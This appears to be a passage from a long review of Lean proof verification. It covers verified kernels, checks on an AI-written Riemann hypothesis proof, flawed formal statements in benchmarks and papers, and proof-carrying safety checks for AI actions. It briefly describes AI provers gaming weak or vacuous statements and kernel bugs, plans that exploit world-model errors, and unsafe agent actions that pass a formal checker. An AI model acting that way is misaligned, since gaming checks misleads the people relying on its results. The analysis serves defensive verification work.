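Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel. Lean and Rocq build inductive types into their kernels, whereas Isabelle and the HOL systems derive them from a few basic axioms. To define a recursive function, for example, Isabelle first proves that a function with the required properties exists. Bugs in the code that constructs this proof do not make the system unsound, and the same is true of any search procedure in an LCF system.

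This approach requires a lot of tedious work from the system's developers, and Paulson suspects there may be technical reasons why it is not used for type theories like Lean's. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For users concerned mainly with soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light. That advice is hard to follow for anyone whose theorem depends on definitions and results in Mathlib.

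### What con-leche's proof establishes

A verified kernel removes programming mistakes without requiring a new proof assistant. Breitner began with a less ambitious plan and, on 30 July, two days after the Collatz bug was reported, asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps. If the program simplified an expression e to e′, it also had to prove, in a small system for set theory, that e and e′ stand for the same set. Each run would then produce evidence for its result, even though nobody had verified the program.

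After a few weeks, this version could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use. Breitner kept one by-product, a tool that constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for it. It does for Lean much of what Paulson recommends, outside the kernel.

Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has a proof that covers all its runs in advance. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura describes it as the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and proven consistent. The theorem concerns *environments*, which are collections of definitions, axioms and theorems:

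every environment that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.

A model assigns a set to each type and an element of that set to each term of the type. A statement is a type and its proof is a term of that type, so the model assigns a nonempty set to every proved statement. It assigns the empty set to False. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the model would have to assign that proof an element of the empty set, which has none. The theorem therefore shows that con-leche cannot accept a proof of False on any input, including files designed to exploit a bug. This covers mistakes in both the logic and the algorithm, which agreement between unverified kernels cannot do, however many there are.

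The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An unconditional proof in Lean that Lean's logic is consistent would therefore show that the logic is inconsistent.

Arthur Adjedj is simplifying Lean's logic to make kernels easier to write and verify, and each change requires a matching change to con-leche and its proof.

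### con-ron and lake check

The consistency proof covers con-leche's source code, but the computer runs a compiled version that relies on Lean's runtime. Lean's compiled code and runtime have had faults, such as the string bug that Trail of Bits found and the memory bug from the lean-zip test. Such a fault could make the compiled con-leche accept a proof that its source code would reject.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The translation, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, connects the Rust code to the proof. A false theorem that passes con-leche because of a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime would pass con-ron only if Rust's had a matching fault. However, the two checkers share their algorithm and rely on the same consistency theorem, so a mistake in that theorem's statement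 would affect both.

Lean 4.35.0, which de Moura presented in October 2026, includes these kernels. The command `lake check` exports a finished project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a separate, sandboxed program. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs the four other kernels in the table and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of risking a wrong answer. The times are from the Lean Kernel Arena in November 2026.

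| Kernel | Language | Origin | What its developers have proved | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | Lean's developers | Nothing | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | Written independently | Nothing | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Verification in progress | 40.3 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | Written by Claude with Breitner | Every accepted environment has a model | 17.0 minutes |
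| con-ron | Rust | Translated from con-leche | It follows con-leche's algorithm | Not available |

Nanoda can use four threads in the Arena, so the times do not compare efficiency exactly. De Moura reports that con-leche executes 69% as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib. Unlike Breitner's first attempt, con-leche has no runtime overhead from its proof.

Carneiro's lean4lean remains useful although con-leche was finished first. It closely follows the official kernel, which everyone uses, so verifying it also tests that kernel's design. De Moura writes that trying to complete the proof for inductive types would have exposed the Collatz bug. In October he expected the verification to be complete within months, and in December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the theoretical part, though nobody had published it.

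The Arena also tests each kernel on small files, 97 that it should reject and 150 that it should accept. In November the official kernel gave the right answer on all of them. Lean4lean rejected all 97 bad files but also seven good ones, which is a failure of completeness, not soundness. Many of the tests use known tricks, including the one from the Collatz file, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a kernel has no undiscovered bugs.

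### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns where a certain function of complex numbers is zero, and it has many consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of it as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The library was too long for anyone to referee by reading it in a few days, but many people could run checkers on it.

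Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the first day's checks, which Claude Code ran:

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors.
- The five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- The copy of Mathlib was identical, byte for byte, to the official one.
- The official kernel accepted every file when it checked them again after compilation.
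- Nanoda and con-leche accepted the complete exported proof, for which nanoda needed about 28 minutes.
- Lean4lean accepted every compiled file.

The list of axioms matters because the library used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string bug. If a proof had exploited the bug through `native_decide`, the list would have included an extra axiom.

Con-leche also has a mode that compares the theorems in a submission with those in a reference file, as comparator does. By the evening of 20 November, it had confirmed that all five theorems matched, while comparator was still running. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that both tools had confirmed the match with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several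 checkers written by other developers in different programming languages had accepted it. The two communities declared their "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

Agreement among so many kernels makes an accidental error very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against an invalid proof designed to pass their checks, as the Collatz file had shown four months earlier. Con-leche's acceptance provides much of the missing assurance, because its theorem holds regardless of how the file was produced.

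### An AI-written checker and the kernel that checked it

Con-leche exists because people worried that the official kernel might accept a false proof, possibly one written by an AI. But Claude wrote con-leche's consistency proof and the official kernel checked it, so the proof would establish nothing if it relied on a bug in that kernel.

This circularity is less damaging than it looks, because the official kernel has to be right about only one fixed proof, which anyone can study and recheck, instead of about every file that strangers submit. Even if the kernel were wrong about that proof, con-leche would still be an ordinary unverified checker. A false theorem could pass only if con-leche also had a fault that the theorem's proof exploited.

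Other kernels can check the consistency proof too. The con-leche project is one of the Arena's large tests, and the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accept it. So does kiota, a Rust kernel that its developer wrote from scratch rather than adapting nanoda. Agreement between these kernels is strong evidence in this case, as long as nobody designed the proof to deceive all of them.

Jared Davis's earlier *A self-verifying theorem prover* starts from a simpler proof checker. This checker is the lowest of eleven levels and allows only the most primitive steps, so people can establish its soundness by reading it. Each higher level accepts new kinds of steps, which make proofs shorter, and comes with a proof that these steps are sound. Trust in the most powerful checker therefore depends on the simplest one. Lean's official kernel is a much larger program than that lowest level, and experts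 missed bugs in it during years of inspection.

Every check of an exported proof depends on the export, the operating system and the hardware. Someone who accepts a theorem because both con-leche and con-ron accepted it also relies on three things:

- The set theory behind the model is consistent.
- The consistency theorem and its definition of "model" express what people take them to mean, and its proof is valid.
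- The compilers and runtimes of Lean and Rust do not both fail on the same proof.

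## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a reliable kernel certifies only the formal statement it receives. Someone has to translate that statement from ordinary mathematics or from an informal idea of how a program should behave. The kernel cannot check this translation because the original is not in a formal language.

Buzzard's November 2026 post on Xena sets out four questions to ask about a Lean project, particularly one written by AI. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes them in full. In short form they are:

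1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Compilers, comparator and additional kernels can largely settle the last three questions, but the first requires a reader who understands both the Lean code and the original claim.

### False, weak and empty statements

Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

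A mistake that makes the formal statement false is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no valid proof. Other mistakes make the formal theorem easier to prove than the intended one.

| Version of the theorem | Consequence |
|---|---|
| a, b and c may be 0 | False, so no valid proof exists |
| a, b and c are positive, but n must be a multiple of 4 | True, but much weaker; Fermat proved this case himself |
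| a, b and c are positive, with a < b and b < a | True only because no numbers meet the conditions |

Logicians call a statement like the last one *vacuous* because its conditions contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the proof takes one line. A prover rewarded for accepted proofs will find this short proof long before it finds Wiles's argument.

Lean's conventions make such slips more likely. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean's library assigns values to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero also gives zero. These conventions don't lead to contradictions, but they change what some formulas mean. The equation (a − b) + b = a is false for the natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 3. The claim that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0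 is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean, because 1/0 = 0.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Such errors are common in the problem collections that researchers use to compare provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five of these collections (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench) in 13 published variants, about 10,000 problems in total. Their programs look for risky patterns, such as a division, and try to prove each one safe, for instance by showing that the denominator is never zero. The programs report a pattern only if this proof fails.

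The audit produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, since a statement can be correct even when a program fails to prove it safe. But for 398, the programs found definite evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample, contradictory conditions or an unsound axiom. Half of these were the ProverBench axioms mentioned earlier. The totals count a fault once for each variant that contains it, so they do not give the share of faulty problems.

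One CombiBench problem shows how contradictory conditions arise. It concerned a sequence W whose smallest period is N, and the Lean version required that W have no period N′ smaller than N. But N′ could be 0, and every sequence trivially has period 0 because shifting it by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the condition, so any conclusion about W could be proved immediately.

Sometimes the original problem is wrong. A ProverBench problem gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but the left side of the equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The formula has x and u swapped. With u + x√3 instead, n = 1 gives x = 1 and y = 4, which is a solution. The Lean version also left out the definition of u, so u could be any integer.

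Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 of the problems with proven faults and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the faulty versions, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected ones and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Impossible problems had therefore lowered the provers' scores. In ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the originals, and repairing them reduced the pass rates instead. The two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that its problems are sound.

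### Lean code and research papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and estimates that for about 38 of these (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in itself. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it published some formalisations before they were finished.

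A reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" can easily miss this difference. A similar case arose in December, with six OpenAI papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, while the papers claim infinitely many. The Lean proof is enough to refute the conjecture, but the claim of infinitely many exceptions still depends on the written arguments.

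Even a complete formalisation can be hard to interpret. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is short, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 of these lines, which are definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

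This is good evidence against definitions that are too narrow. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a wrong definition removed a real group from the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that is too broad would make the theorem easier to prove. In the extreme case, defining "sporadic group" as any finite simple group would make the classification trivial. Someone still has to read the definitions to rule out such errors.

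An unproved conjecture lacks even that evidence. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had reviewed before the proof appeared.

### The Navier–Stokes question

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for deciding whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, along with a Lean formalisation.

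The proof uses an external force acting on the fluid. The official Clay problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows such a force in option C. But Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of a fluid without one. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem is not. Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force.

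A Lean statement can therefore match the official wording exactly and still miss what most specialists wanted to know. Here the gap was in an expert's own text, which had been public for 26 years. A search for any proof that satisfies the wording is likely to find such gaps, because a version of the problem that the wording allows but nobody intended is often easier to prove.

### A correct Lean proof beside an unverified paper

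A separate dispute concerns OpenAI's written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalisation. In one, the theorem is fixed and the AI may give any Lean proof of it, using the written proof as a guide if it helps. In the other, the AI must faithfully translate every definition, lemma and argument in the written proof. Success at the first task doesn't show that the written proof is right.

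They illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked it to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the argument the model was supposed to translate was still wrong.

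OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files contain similar differences. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code also bounds the effect of pressure with a different inequality, proved by a different method. The Lean versions were enough for the final theorem, but a mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 as the paper states it is relying on a claim that Lean has not checked.

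Bastounis and colleagues object to treating the Lean code as a check of the paper. They accept that the code shows the final theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

Their general result is about a different problem. Suppose a textbook lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, with whole-number coefficients. For some index e, the author defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

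pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but the passage makes sense only if nₑ exists. If every n has a solution, there is nothing to translate.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 9, no algorithm can decide for every e whether nₑ exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem. They add further layers of "for all" and "there exists" to the definition to obtain versions at any finite level of the standard hierarchy of undecidable problems. They conclude that no AI can always give either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists.

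Retrying until Lean accepts a translation does not ensure that the translation says what was meant. With the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no smallest exception exists. But Lean's operation for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this operation therefore sets nₑ to 0 and r to 1 without raising an error, and Lean confirms that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

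The theorem is a worst-case result about a translator that must settle every passage. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", or to one that adds "assuming that nₑ exists" and tells the reader. Human translators have no general method for deciding these cases either. The theorem also does not explain the differences in the Navier–Stokes files, where the AI had to find a proof that compiles but did not have to keep the paper's lemmas. Neither the theorem nor the examples depend on the other, and the examples are the more practical warning.

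Nobody seems to have published a direct reply by early December 2026. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) discuss the same proof without mentioning the paper, and they largely agree with it on the facts. They have little doubt that OpenAI's solution is correct, in large part because it has been formalised, but they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They also say that many of the papers in the October release differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways.

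Meta's project to formalise 26 textbooks, which Hales lists among the year's milestones, attempted the harder task of translating whole texts. Its developers used other AI models to judge whether the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who read the results. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the parts of an algebraic geometry book the system had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib. These comments cover only some of the books.

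### Ways to check a statement

The simplest precaution is for a person to write or approve the statement before the proof search begins. A program such as Lean's comparator can then confirm that the submitted proof proves that statement and not a variant. This works well when the statement is short and uses familiar definitions, but less well when the reader has to check 5,600 lines of new ones, and even experts make mistakes.

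A reviewed library reduces how much each reader has to check. Mathlib's definitions have passed human review, and people who build on a definition tend to notice when it behaves oddly. A library that nobody uses isn't tested this way. Avigad and colleagues recall that when Math Inc. produced an AI-written formalisation of results on sphere packing, the original project team began to clean up the code but found it easier to start over. But if a definition in a shared library is wrong, every theorem that uses it will concern the wrong concept, even though it may still be valid in Lean.

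Test lemmas check a definition against known facts, but they exclude only the errors that somebody thought of. For a new definition of "even", one can prove that 4 is even and 3 is not. The proof about 3 would fail if the definition made every number even. For the smallest sporadic group, one can prove that the defined group has exactly 7,920 elements.

Automatic tools can search for counterexamples. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention Nitpick and Quickcheck. Nitpick turns an Isabelle statement into a SAT problem and looks for a small case where the statement fails, while Quickcheck tries random values. Either approach should quickly find the zeros in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem. A prover can also try to derive a contradiction from the conditions alone, which would expose the version with a < b and b < a. But neither test would catch the version restricted to multiples of 4, because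 that statement is true and its conditions are consistent.

A surprisingly easy proof is another warning sign. Harmonic's Aristotle found a trivial proof of the Lean version of Problem 124 in the collection of Erdős's problems. Nobody had noticed until then that this version was weaker than Erdős had intended.

Language models can compare the formal and informal versions directly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, asking the models about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. The models were better at detecting wrong definitions than formulas that misrepresented the original claim. They can help an expert decide what to read first, but Meta's experience suggests that their verdicts should not be final.

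The most thorough method is for two people or teams to formalise the claim independently and then prove in Lean that each version implies the other. If only one version contains an error that changes its meaning, the equivalence proof should fail. Both versions can still contain the same mistake, especially if the same language model wrote both. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean code back into English is not an independent check either, because that translation can also be wrong.

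Some mathematicians want more than a correct statement and a valid proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman accepts claims that Lean has verified but regards doing so as essentially an appeal to authority. Friedman argues that a certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for studying a result until one is personally convinced.

### Proofs about effects in the world

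A mathematical statement can at least be compared with a mathematical idea. It is harder to state what an AI system should and shouldn't do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers should nevertheless require proofs about this. Their framework has three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world
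- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

The certificate may cover a single plan instead of the whole AI. The AI then proposes the plan, and the system carries it out only if a checker accepts the proof. Dalrymple later led Safeguarded AI, a British research programme that set out to build tools for this.

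The main objection is that no proof can validate the world model. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second, and a proof shows that it can always stop within one metre. The stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ measures the grip of the floor and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The model assumes that μ is at least 0.3, which gives a distance of at most 0.68 metres, so the proof is valid. The proof contains no error, but its assumption is false on an oily patch with μ = 0.1, where the robot needs about two metres to stop.

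Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is relative to its world model. They reply that the model needs only enough detail for the task and the specification, and that it can allow for uncertainty by covering a wide range of possibilities. In the example, the designers could assume only that μ is at least 0.1. The proof would then require a speed of no more than 1.4 metres per second, so the wider guarantee comes with a lower speed limit. Experts can also inspect an explicit model and test its predictions, and a monitor can switch the system to a safe mode when observations contradict the model.

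This reply is most convincing when engineers already understand the physics of the machine, as with the moving systems in LLM2Cert. It is weaker for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company, because nobody has a model of patients or markets that reliably covers what might go wrong. A monitor also helps only if it measures the right quantity and reacts in time. A capable proposer that searches for plans with valid proofs may tend to select plans that exploit an error in the model, as provers exploit errors in a harness.

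*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attempts only computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given certain inputs. Semantic verification, which would show that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct, would require a formal description of the world. One of the paper's certificates, for example, can block an answer that contradicts the documents the system has retrieved, but it does not protect against errors in the documents themselves.

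Koomullil also tested a checker for the actions of an AI agent. The agent proposes an operation on a computer's files, and a program allows it only if Lean confirms that the operation meets conditions written in advance. In a sandbox, the checker blocked 67% of deliberately inserted unsafe actions, which was below its 95% target but above the 28% blocked by a simple list of forbidden commands. It blocked none of the harmless operations. The remaining unsafe actions passed the formal check because some conditions were too narrow to rule them out. The designers could use the log to find those conditions and extend them.
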